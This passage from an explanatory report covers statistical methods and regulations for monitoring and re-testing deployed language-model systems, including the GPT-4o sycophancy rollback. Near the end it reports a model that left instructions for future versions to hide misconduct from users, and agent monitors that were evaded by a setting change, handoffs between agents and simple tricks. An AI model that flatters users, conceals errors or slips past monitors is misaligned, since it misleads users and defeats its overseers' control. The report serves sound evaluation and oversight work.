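| Shadow running | Nobody, if the new version can't take actions | A second model, perhaps another company's, processes their questions | How people respond to the new answers |
| Limited release | The small share who get it | The same people may get every early version | Effects on kinds of people outside the group |
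| Randomised comparison | Everyone assigned to it, often half of those in the trial | The others keep the old version's faults | Effects that appear after the trial ends |

The methods can overlap, since an operator can choose the people in a limited release at random. Shadow running resembles a simulation built from past conversations, but it uses current questions and documents. If the benefits agency's new version could send letters, that ability would need to be switched off during a shadow run, or claimants would receive a letter from each version.

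For safety-critical networks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends starting with shadow running and moving to live traffic only once the operator has put limits on the risk. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives similar advice for high-risk uses of language models and adds that a limited release should have stopping criteria fixed beforehand. Otherwise, the people who want the release to succeed will set those criteria after seeing the results.

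Shadow running can also greatly reduce grading. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that when two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so that question doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose the agency shadow-runs a new version on 10,000 yes-or-no eligibility questions and the two versions agree on 9,700. Before anyone grades an answer, the agency knows that accuracy on these questions has fallen by at most 3 percentage points. If caseworkers then grade the 300 disagreements and find the old version right in 160 and the new one in 140, accuracy has fallen by 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 points.

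In Balachandran's tests on replayed data, 56% of harmless updates needed no grading. When grading was needed, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for grading randomly chosen questions. The guarantees don't extend to open-ended conversation, where two versions rarely write the same words. The agency could therefore use the method for the verdict on eligibility but not for the explanation that follows it.

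### How long a limited release has to run

A hypothetical company's limited release handles 10,000 conversations a day. The old version produced a certain harmful output in 20 of every 100,000 conversations. The new version produces it in 40, though the company doesn't know this yet. Over ten days, or 100,000 conversations, the company should expect about 20 harmful outputs if the rate hasn't changed and about 40 if it has doubled.

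The actual counts will scatter around those averages. If harmful outputs are rare and independent, the chance of seeing exactly k of them when the average is m follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If the company sets its alarm at 29, the alarm will go off falsely 3.4% of the time (the chance of 29 or more when m is 20) and catch a doubling 97.1% of the time (the chance of 29 or more when m is 40). An alarm at 25 would catch more than 99% of doublings but go off falsely 16% of the time.

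This performance depends on the expected counts of 20 and 40, so a rarer harm takes proportionally longer.

| Rate before and after, per 100,000 | Conversations needed | Time at 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 400 | 10,000 | 1 day |
| 20 and 40 | 100,000 | 10 days |
| 2 and 4 | 1 million | 100 days |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 10 million | 2 years and 9 months |

Smaller changes also take longer to detect. The company would need roughly 1.2 million conversations, or four months, to detect a rise from 20 to 25 per 100,000 about as reliably.

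The benefits agency's wrongful refusals also occur at a rate of 20 per 100,000 answers, but it receives only 50,000 questions a month. If a tenth of those go to the new version, it will take 20 months to collect 100,000 answers. The agency can't wait that long, so it has to rely on checking the dangerous answers before claimants see them.

Some published advice allows far too little time to detect a change in rare harms. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests giving a new prompt 5–10% of traffic and watching response times, errors and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to find out that a system crashes or answers slowly, but in two days the company in the example would expect only 4 harmful outputs at the old rate and 8 at the new one. An alarm set at 8 would go off about 5% of the time when the rate hasn't changed, and would miss the doubling 45% of the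 time.

All these figures assume that graders make no mistakes and that the company knows the old rate exactly. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the data can shift during the comparison itself, so the old rate may also be out of date. If a new benefits rule takes effect in the first week, the agency may see more errors whichever version it runs. A randomised comparison deals with this because both groups ask about the new rule, but the second group adds noise. With 10,000 conversations a day in each group, the company would need nearly twice as long as in the ten-day example. If the old version kept nine-tenths of the traffic, the company could measure the old rate much more precisely and would need only about one day more than in that example.

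### Why daily checks mislead

Ten days is a long time to leave a bad version running, so the company will want to look at the numbers every day. At the old rate it should expect two harmful outputs a day, and it will see five or more on about 5% of days by chance. An alarm at five therefore looks reasonably cautious. But if the company runs thirty independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

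1 − 0.95^30 = 0.785, or about 79%.

The company could raise the daily alarm threshold to eight, which would cut the chance of a false alarm over 30 days to about 3%. But if the rate doubled, the alarm would then go off on only 5% of days, and the company would take about 20 days on average to notice. The daily test is weak because it uses only one day's data.

Pooling all the data so far before each check uses more information, but each check is still another chance for noise to cross the threshold. The chance of an error only grows more slowly, because the results overlap. Repeated checks can also lead to a bad version being approved. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulated updates that changed behaviour outside their declared scope in 2% of cases, the most that the test was supposed to tolerate. Recalculating an ordinary statistical limit after every five samples, and approving the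 update as soon as the limit looked low enough, gave wrong approvals 33% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The same mistake occurs when monitoring language models. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) evaluated what he describes as the usual industry practice of repeating a standard test on recent data whenever a new observation arrives. This practice raised false alarms in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

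### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one day to the next. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as a case of the problem that the statistician E. S. Page addressed in 1954, which is to detect a change quickly without too many false alarms. The chart tracks one number, S, which starts at zero:

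S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

- x_t is the number of harmful outputs on day t.
- k is an allowance that lies between the old daily average and the average that the company wants to detect.
- The company raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h, and then sets S back to zero.

On ordinary days x is usually below k, so S stays near zero. After the rate rises, x is usually above k and S climbs. For Poisson counts with an old average of 2 and a new one of 4, the best allowance is

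k = (4 − 2) / ln(4/2) = 2.9

The threshold depends on how often the company can put up with false alarms. Under a general result that *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets out, the average time to a false alarm is at least γ days if

h = ln(γ) / ln(4/2)

If false alarms are to be at least a year apart on average, γ is 365 and h is 5.9/0.693, or 8.5. The chart might run as follows if the rate doubled after day 4.

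| Day | Harmful outputs | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 7.7 |
| 11 | 4 | 8.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the seventh day after the change, although no day had more than six harmful outputs. The average delay would be about eight days.

A CUSUM chart suits a system that stays in service for a long time and might change on any day. But it needs a good estimate of the old rate, and it will give false alarms if it runs for long enough, though the company can choose how often.

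### A test that remains valid whenever one stops

Another remedy limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. It works like a series of bets. Suppose the company assigns users at random to two equal groups, one for each version. If the versions are equally safe, each harmful output is as likely to come from one group as from the other. A gambler who suspects the new version starts with £1 and bets a third of his money on it each time a harmful output appears:

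W_n = W_(n−1) × (1 + z_n/3)

Here W is the gambler's money, and z is +1 if the output came from the new version and −1 if it came from the old one. He multiplies his money by 4/3 when he is right and by 2/3 when he is wrong. If the versions are equally safe, the multiplier averages 1, so he can't expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that he ever turns £1 into £20 to at most 1 in 20, however often he counts his money and whenever he decides to stop.

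The company can therefore check after every harmful output and stop as soon as W reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a different error rate α, the threshold is 1/α. Suppose the first 30 harmful outputs include 20 from the new version and 10 from the old:

(4/3)^20 × (2/3)^10 = 5.5

That isn't enough, so the trial continues. If the split had been 22 to 8, W would have been 21.9 and the company could have withdrawn the new version. If the new version doubles the rate of harmful outputs and each group has 10,000 conversations a day, reaching the threshold takes about 55 harmful outputs on average, or nine days.

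Betting a third of the money suits a doubling in the rate of harmful outputs, because the new version then produces two-thirds of them. The company can change the size of the bet as it learns more, if it sets each bet before seeing the next result. It should also count each user at most once, to keep the results independent.

This test is slow to detect a change that begins late. Suppose the two versions are equally safe for 30 days, and then an edit to the new version's instructions doubles its rate of harmful outputs. By day 30, about 120 harmful outputs, split evenly between the versions, have reduced the gambler's £1 to less than a tenth of a penny. After the edit he needs about a month to reach £20, instead of the nine days he would need starting from £1. The CUSUM chart is better for late changes because S never falls below zero.

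A test that can be stopped at any time also requires stronger evidence than a single test on the same data. In one set of comparisons between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the sequential test left five of nine pairs unresolved, one more than a fixed-size test. This is a small drawback for an operator who will check the results every day anyway.

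### Applications to language models

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that sequential tests let Netflix monitor limited releases of ordinary software continuously and stop them automatically. Richter, He and colleagues applied a sequential test to the toxicity of a language model's output, and could detect changes with hundreds of prompts (*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, 2024). They had chosen toxicity as their measure in advance, but an operator often doesn't know what an update will change.

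Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, using clinical notes from the University of California, San Francisco that an AI scribe had drafted and clinicians had corrected. They took drafts and corrections from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. At each step, their program used earlier notes to guess what had changed, then bet that the next note would differ in that way from 30 notes written before the update. To avoid the late-start problem, the method adds a new £1 bet at every observation and keeps the old ones running.

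The programs that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. One of them also described the change in plain language. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure a note or delete unnecessary material, as many of the rheumatologists had reported. The alarm had detected an improvement, but this kind of test only detects a difference, so someone still has to decide whether it is a good one. The researchers knew the date of the update and built their data streams around it, so the study doesn't show how well the method would detect an unannounced change over months of normal work.

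An alarm may also mean that the AI grader has changed. To check for this, Li keeps a fixed set of answers that people have already graded and has the AI grader mark some of them again throughout the monitoring. A change in the product can't affect those old answers, so if their marks move, the grader has changed. When Li replaced one version of a Gemini grader with another, a betting test on the fixed answers detected the switch in all 60 runs, and the switch was never misattributed to the product. A method closely related to the CUSUM chart kept false alarms under control but detected the same switch only 8% of the time, evidently because the shift in marks was small.

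Evidence that an update is harmless is useful too. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, run four betting tests together and stop when they can conclude that an update is better, worse or not different enough to matter. People label a few prompts, which an AI judge helps to choose. Under a common rule for choosing them, which rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident, the tests needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The judge can still be badly wrong on those prompts, so the tests have to make small bets in case one is selected, and evidence builds slowly.

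### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

None of these methods helps an operator who measures the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

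OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased the sycophancy.

Before release, the new model generally did well in offline tests, including tests of its behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in its launch process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the good test results against the testers' vague unease,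 and it decided to launch.

Events then moved quickly.

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began the rollout, and completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching early use and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday 28 April:** It began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

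OpenAI's A/B tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A more agreeable model can do well on all three, so testing with a hundred times as many users would probably have led OpenAI to the same wrong conclusion with more confidence. OpenAI had also added user ratings to the model's training, so those ratings were a poor independent check on the result.

Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts' impressions. That seems right with hindsight, although OpenAI's accounts don't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. A vague worry justifies a few days' investigation, even if it is a weak reason to cancel a release. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes one way to investigate. A language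 model compares some of the two versions' answers and suggests how they differ, and a blind test on other answers checks whether each suggestion is true. With GPT-4o, one suggestion might have been that the new version agreed with users more often.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to improve its offline and A/B tests. It also said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within a week of the rollback, so they aren't evidence that the new process works better.

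The speed of the rollout mattered too. After the A/B test, OpenAI took about a day to expand the release from the first wider group of users to everyone. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Pausing at 5% of them for the weekend would have limited the faulty model to about 25 million people. OpenAI would have had fewer complaints to learn from, but probably still enough.

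### Early users bear the risk

A limited release protects most users by exposing a few of them to faults first. In the company's ten-day example, the doubled rate causes about 20 extra harmful outputs. If the limited release is 5% of traffic, an immediate full release would have caused about 400 in the same period. That is a strong argument for releasing in stages, but the users who received those 20 outputs weren't protected, and they probably didn't know they were part of a trial.

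An operator can reduce this unfairness by running the new version in shadow first and choosing a different random group each time. It can also give early users extra protection, such as having a caseworker check the new version's most dangerous answers. Asking for volunteers is fairer still, but volunteers tend to be more confident with technology than other users and may spot mistakes that others would believe.

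Keeping people on the old version can also harm them. If the new version halves the number of wrongful refusals, every week of delay costs some families money. The agency can therefore run a second sequential test to check whether the new version is safer, and widen the release as soon as the evidence meets the test's threshold.

### A small group may not resemble later users

Releasing first to staff or volunteers can mislead in the same way as an unrepresentative pilot. A group chosen at random from current users will resemble them, apart from chance differences, but it leaves out people who aren't users yet. Attackers, for example, may take little interest in a system until everyone can use it.

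Even with a random group, the overall rate can hide harm to a minority. Suppose the harmful output doubles from 20 to 40 per 100,000, but only for the tenth of users who write in a language other than English. The overall rate rises to 22, and the ten-day alarm at 29 goes off only 9% of the time. Li found the same problem in an experiment where quality fell on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the fall, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

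Tracking groups separately takes longer, because a group with a tenth of the conversations needs ten times as long to reach the same counts. The agency could shorten the wait by giving the new version to a larger share of claimants in that group, but this would expose more of them to its mistakes.

Widening the release quickly can also strain human monitoring. Rao and colleagues list this strain among the barriers that practitioners reported. If the agency goes from 5% of claimants to 50% and keeps checking the same share of answers, caseworkers will have ten times as many to read.

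### Slow and irreversible harms

Some harms take longer to appear than any reasonable trial lasts. A flattering answer, for example, may please someone today and lead to a bad decision three months later. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

An operator can look for slow harms by keeping a random group on the old version for several months after everyone else has moved. The agency could then compare how many people in each group applied for benefits and how many received them. The supplier would have to keep the old model available, and the agency would have to decide how long it can justify withholding an improvement. The agency would also learn of any harm only after most claimants had used the new version for months.

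Rolling back doesn't help with irreversible harm. OpenAI could restore the old model in a day, but it couldn't undo what people had done on the new one's advice. If an agent could delete an agency's only copy of its records, the operator should remove that ability before the limited release starts.

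## When a system must be tested again

The benefits chatbot changes in some way almost every day, and the agency can't repeat its pilot each time, so it needs rules for when to test again. A re-test trigger is a date, a change to the system or a warning signal that requires the operator to evaluate the system again.

- A *date* trigger requires a test at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, even if nothing seems to have happened.
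- A *change* trigger requires a test when someone alters part of the system, including who uses it.
- A *warning signal* requires a test when a measurement crosses a limit, as when complaints jump or a statistical alarm goes off.

### Three events at the benefits agency

Suppose three things happen in one year. In February the supplier updates the model without telling anyone, and wrongful refusals rise from 10 a month to 40, which is about one extra family a day. In May the agency adds 3,000 pages about disability benefits. In September a refugee charity starts sending its clients to the chatbot, and the share of questions in languages other than English rises from 1% to 10%.

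| Event | Date: a full test every quarter | Change: a test before any known change | Warning signal: automatic daily checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent model update | Catches it about six weeks late on average | Misses it | Catches it within days |
| New documents | Catches it late, and only if someone has added questions about them | Catches it before claimants see a bad answer | Catches it after claimants have seen bad answers |
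| New group of users | Catches it late, and only if the test uses recent questions | Misses it, unless the charity tells the agency | Catches it early if the agency tracks languages |

At five minutes per answer, a quarterly test of 1,000 answers takes about 83 hours, or 333 hours a year. Even if the test always catches the February update, about 45 extra families will have received a wrongful refusal before it does.

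A nightly run of 500 fixed questions would catch the update much sooner, and nobody has to grade the answers because software compares each verdict with the previous night's. Perhaps 15 verdicts change on an ordinary night, because the model's answers vary, and 60 change on the night of the update. The jump doesn't show whether the new answers are worse, but a caseworker can read all 60 in five hours. If the agency acts within three days, the update harms about three extra families.

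The change trigger is clearly best for the disability pages. Before publishing them, the agency can grade the answers to 100 questions about disability and 200 older questions, in case the search tool now finds a disability page when someone asks about housing. The grading takes 25 hours.

Changes in the charity's clients are harder to plan for, because they happen without anyone at the agency altering anything. Software can easily count the languages of incoming questions, and if the share in new languages rises from 1% to 10%, that is a good reason to test 200 questions in those languages. This rise can be detected sooner than a rise in errors, because someone would first have to find the errors.

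The agency should therefore use change triggers for whatever it controls and warning signals for the rest. It should also run a full test once or twice a year to catch problems nobody thought to watch for.

Rules that require retesting after a change have to exclude most changes. If the agency ran the 83-hour test after every daily edit to its guidance, it would need about 15 people working on the test full time. Lawmakers and regulators have tried several ways of deciding which changes require a new test.

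### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's main testing duties cover "high-risk" systems, including some that affect access to jobs, education and essential services. These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

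The European Commission's *Article 72* contains the amended text. Providers, roughly the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name, must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also study how it interacts with other AI systems. They must write a monitoring plan, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for it by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of these duties applies.

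Article 72 therefore obliges providers to look for warning signals but sets no date or threshold for a new test. The Act's trigger is a *substantial modification*, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a system meets the requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* treats a system changed in this way as a new one that needs a new assessment. It exempts systems that keep learning in use, if the provider specified the changes in advance and assessed them.

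It's unclear whether this trigger would apply to any of the agency's three events. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, works through similar cases in recruitment. When a vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, the answer depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated such updates. The case closest to the charity's clients is a retailer that had software assessed for entry-level jobs and then uses it for every vacancy. CERRE considers that case ambiguous too, and wants guidance on purposes that expand within one listed use. The disability pages might be an example.

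A hospital example shows how a change can fall outside the definition of a substantial modification. One program scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. The first program's maker recalibrates it on more recent patients, as it had said it would, and its accuracy improves. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the unchanged alarm program may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous, although neither program has clearly been substantially modified. Article 72's reference to other AI systems may help here, if the makers share their data.

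The trigger can also affect staged release. CERRE points out that an A/B test of a modified high-risk system might count as deploying it, which could require a new assessment before the trial. The Act separately allows real-world tests of high-risk systems, with a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

### Federal agencies in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), OMB's current memorandum on federal AI use (M-25-21), includes all three kinds of trigger. For each high-impact use, an agency must write an impact assessment that includes a schedule of periodic reassessments and the tests it will run after a "significant modification". The agency must also monitor for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its data or the context of its use. The memorandum required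 agencies to document their compliance within a year, by April 2026. If a high-impact use doesn't comply and has no waiver, the agency must safely end it.

A significant modification is one that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". This is a better criterion than the EU's for deciding when to test again, because it depends on whether people can still rely on the old results. It also covers changes in context, so the charity's clients could count as such a change even though the chatbot is the same.

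The memorandum is weaker on enforcement. Vought sets no maximum interval between reassessments and requires testing and human review only "where feasible". An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Someone who took no part in development must review the impact assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency.

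These duties may not apply to the benefits chatbot. The memorandum presumes that AI used in applications for federal benefits is high-impact, but only where its output is a principal basis for an agency's decision. Under the EU Act, a provider can argue that a system which only does preparatory work isn't high-risk, though the authorities can disagree. A chatbot that explains rules and leaves decisions to caseworkers might therefore fall outside both sets of rules. This is a serious gap, because a family that is wrongly told it doesn't qualify, and believes it, never applies, so no caseworker ever reviews its claim.

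### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. Its final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan describes the intended changes to a device's AI software, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

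Suppose a company sells software that finds broken wrists on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on new images from the same type of scanner if the new version finds at least 95% of fractures in a test set the developers have never seen. A version that also looks for tumours would be outside the plan, however well it performed.

The benefits agency could write a similar plan for a change it makes every April:

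- **Change:** replace the income limits and nothing else.
- **Test:** ask 60 questions about incomes just above and below the new limits, all of which the chatbot must answer correctly. Then run the 500-question regression suite, with no more than five new failures.
- **If it fails:** send questions about income to a caseworker until engineers have fixed the problem.

The main advantage is that the agency sets the pass mark before anyone has a result to defend. Under the FDA's system, an outsider also reviews it. The drawback is that if the approved test misses a type of problem, it will miss that problem in every later change.

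The method suits narrow changes with predictable effects, but a new language model is much harder to cover. For example, a plan written before GPT-4's 2023 update would probably not have included a test on prime numbers. The agency can still write down its tests for a new model, but it should also search for unexpected failures and release the model in stages.

### Safety cases that change with the evidence

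A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. A safety case that is written at launch and never updated has the same weakness as a one-off test. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose tying each claim to indicators that the operator keeps measuring. When an indicator passes its limit, the claim is considered unsettled until someone re-examines it.

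Suppose the agency holds every "you don't qualify" answer until a caseworker approves it. It wants to claim that no more than three eligible families a month receive a wrongful refusal. The number depends on three quantities:

wrongful refusals received = (refusals drafted) × (share that are wrong) × (share of wrong ones that caseworkers miss)

The agency sets a limit on each.

| Indicator | Value at launch | Limit |
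|---|---|---|
| Refusals drafted each month | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Share that are wrong | 1% | 1.5% |
| Share of wrong refusals that caseworkers miss | 10% | 15% |

At launch, the expected number is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 a month. If all three indicators reach their limits, it rises to 1,200 × 0.015 × 0.15, or 2.7 a month, so the claim holds as long as every indicator stays within its limit.

In September the charity's clients arrive, and the chatbot drafts 1,600 refusals. That breaks the first limit, so the agency must test the claim again. If nothing else had changed, caseworkers would be expected to miss 1.6 wrong refusals a month, which is still acceptable. But they now have 80 hours of checking a month instead of 50, and they may be rushing. The agency mixes 100 refusals that it knows to be wrong into their queue, and they miss 25. The expected number is now 1,600 × 0.01 × 0.25, or 4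 a month, so the claim is false.

The agency assigns another caseworker and repeats the check, and the share of wrong refusals missed returns to 10%. It also grades a sample of refusals to the new group and finds that about 1% are wrong, as before. The claim holds again, with 1.6 wrong refusals missed a month. To allow up to 2,000 drafted refusals in future, the agency has to tighten the other limits, for example to 1.25% wrong and 12% missed, which gives exactly 3 a month.

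An ordinary re-test might have produced a new accuracy score for the chatbot but missed the actual problem, that the caseworkers had too much to read. The agency found this problem through its safety case because the case specified how much its argument depended on the caseworkers' checks.

However, the argument also depends on the software recognising every refusal so that it can hold it, and the table has no indicator for this. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the other 49,000 answers discourages an eligible family in vaguer words, such as "this benefit is mainly for people without savings". About five families a month would then receive a wrongful refusal that no caseworker had seen, which alone would make the claim false. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the agency would have to grade about 30,000 of those answers and find no example. It can't afford that, so it should narrow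 its claim to refusals that the software recognises and state the rest as an open risk. A safety case with precise limits can look complete when it isn't, and someone who didn't write it is more likely to notice what is missing.

### Unannounced model changes

A change can trigger retesting only if the people responsible for testing know about it. CERRE finds that the AI Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about modifications. The Act doesn't appear to require someone who modifies a system to notify its original provider, and it's unclear what a provider must tell the organisations that use its system.

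Contracts are the usual remedy. For high-risk systems, the Act helps somewhat by requiring component suppliers to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access needed for compliance. Federal agencies have less to rely on, since M-25-21 only encourages them to consider contract terms on monitoring and evaluation. A small customer may have no power to negotiate with a large AI company, but it can pin a model version if the supplier offers one and run the nightly comparison without anyone's permission. The comparison will miss any update that doesn't affect the answers to its fixed questions, so the customer still needs to run a full test occasionally.

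### Thresholds that never trigger a test

Whoever pays for a re-test has a reason to set the threshold so high that no change triggers one. Under the EU's definition, a change that the provider foresaw and planned isn't a substantial modification, so a provider can also avoid re-tests by covering more changes in the first assessment. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define that assessment.

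Small updates can also add up to a large change without any of them crossing the threshold. Suppose the agency re-tests only if an update raises wrongful refusals by more than 10% compared with the previous version, and ten updates in a row each raise them by 9%. None triggers a test, but wrongful refusals rise from 10 families a month to nearly 24, a factor of 1.09^10, or about 2.4.

The agency can prevent this by comparing each version with the one it originally approved. The second update would then trigger a test, because two 9% increases compound to about 19%. CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for the EU, a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it says regulators should weigh this against the extra work. CERRE generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Its members include Apple and Microsoft, which supported or contributed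 to the series and would benefit from such an exemption. The report states that its views are the author's alone.

It also helps to derive the threshold from the harm the organisation is willing to accept, as in the safety case, because an official who wants a looser limit then has to argue openly for accepting harm to more families. Outside assessors could check the reasoning, but only if they have access to it.

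### The burden on small organisations

Frequent re-testing takes staff time and can delay improvements. If the agency has to spend two weeks testing an update that halves wrongful refusals, about two or three more families will be wrongly refused benefits in the meantime. CERRE warns that too broad a definition of substantial modification could discourage organisations from improving their systems at all.

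The rules allow organisations to do less. Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. CERRE also notes that the EU's general guide to product rules doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a change hasn't affected. This works well when an organisation knows what a change has affected. Organisations often know this when they change a document, but seldom when they change a model.

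A very small organisation may do better to check answers than to test the system. If a charity's chatbot answers 500 questions a month and drafts refusals as often as the agency's, it will draft about ten. The charity could never collect enough cases to measure a rare error, but a volunteer can check ten refusals in half an hour. These checks protect clients from the most serious mistake after any change to the system, announced or not, as long as the volunteer knows the rules and the software recognises the refusals.

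### Duties without proven methods

The law may also require monitoring that nobody yet knows how to do well. NIST found that practitioners lack agreed methods, and the EU's technical standards are more than a year late. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. A provider that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so without the standards each provider has to guess what the authorities will accept. Some will probably produce plans that look thorough but measure whatever is easiest.

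The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards were missing. The delay is fair to companies, but people will go on using these systems in the meantime. Lawmakers could instead start with duties that don't depend on better methods. An organisation can already log which version gave each answer, keep the records long enough to investigate a fault, grade a random sample of answers and publish the sample's size with the result. If researchers later develop a better way to find wrongful refusals, the agency could apply it to old logs and contact families that the first check missed, as long as it had kept a way to reach them.

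## Evaluators working inside the developer

The benefits agency can test its own chatbot whenever it likes, but it knows almost nothing about how its supplier trains the model or what the supplier's staff do when they find something alarming. Outside testers often know little more. They usually get a finished or nearly finished model over the internet, sometimes for only a few days. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five working days and got four. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 working days are often necessary.

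In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Inspectors already work on site in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

### What evaluators can see from inside

A test of the finished model shows only how it behaves at the end of training. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine the training as well, by looking at saved versions of the model from partway through, records of what it did and which behaviour earned rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs. OpenAI found that during training GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who received only the final version might find no such instructions, and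 couldn't tell whether the developer had removed the habit or taught the model to conceal it.

Developers also use models in their own work before anyone else gets them, often with fewer restrictions. Whether this is safe depends partly on the company's security and monitoring, which a test of the model can't measure.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI developer in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a change to one setting made agents' activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The system also missed work that agents had passed to other agents,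 and simple tricks fooled the monitors even when the monitors had been warned.

One person found several faults in three weeks that an outsider would probably have missed. This is good evidence that access helps, but it doesn't show how many faults remained. In its published account, METR doesn't mention testing what happens after a monitor raises a flag, and Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated how well people review flags.

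### GovAI's seven questions

In a September 2026 paper published by GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, Charnock and colleagues argue that many of the risks from advanced AI depend on how developers use and oversee it internally. Outsiders testing a copy of a developer's systems would struggle to verify that it matched the real ones, which change constantly. Evaluators on site can examine the real systems and question the people who built them. On-site access can also be safer for the developer than remote access, which may expose passwords and other credentials over the internet.

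The paper sets out seven questions that developers and evaluators have to settle.

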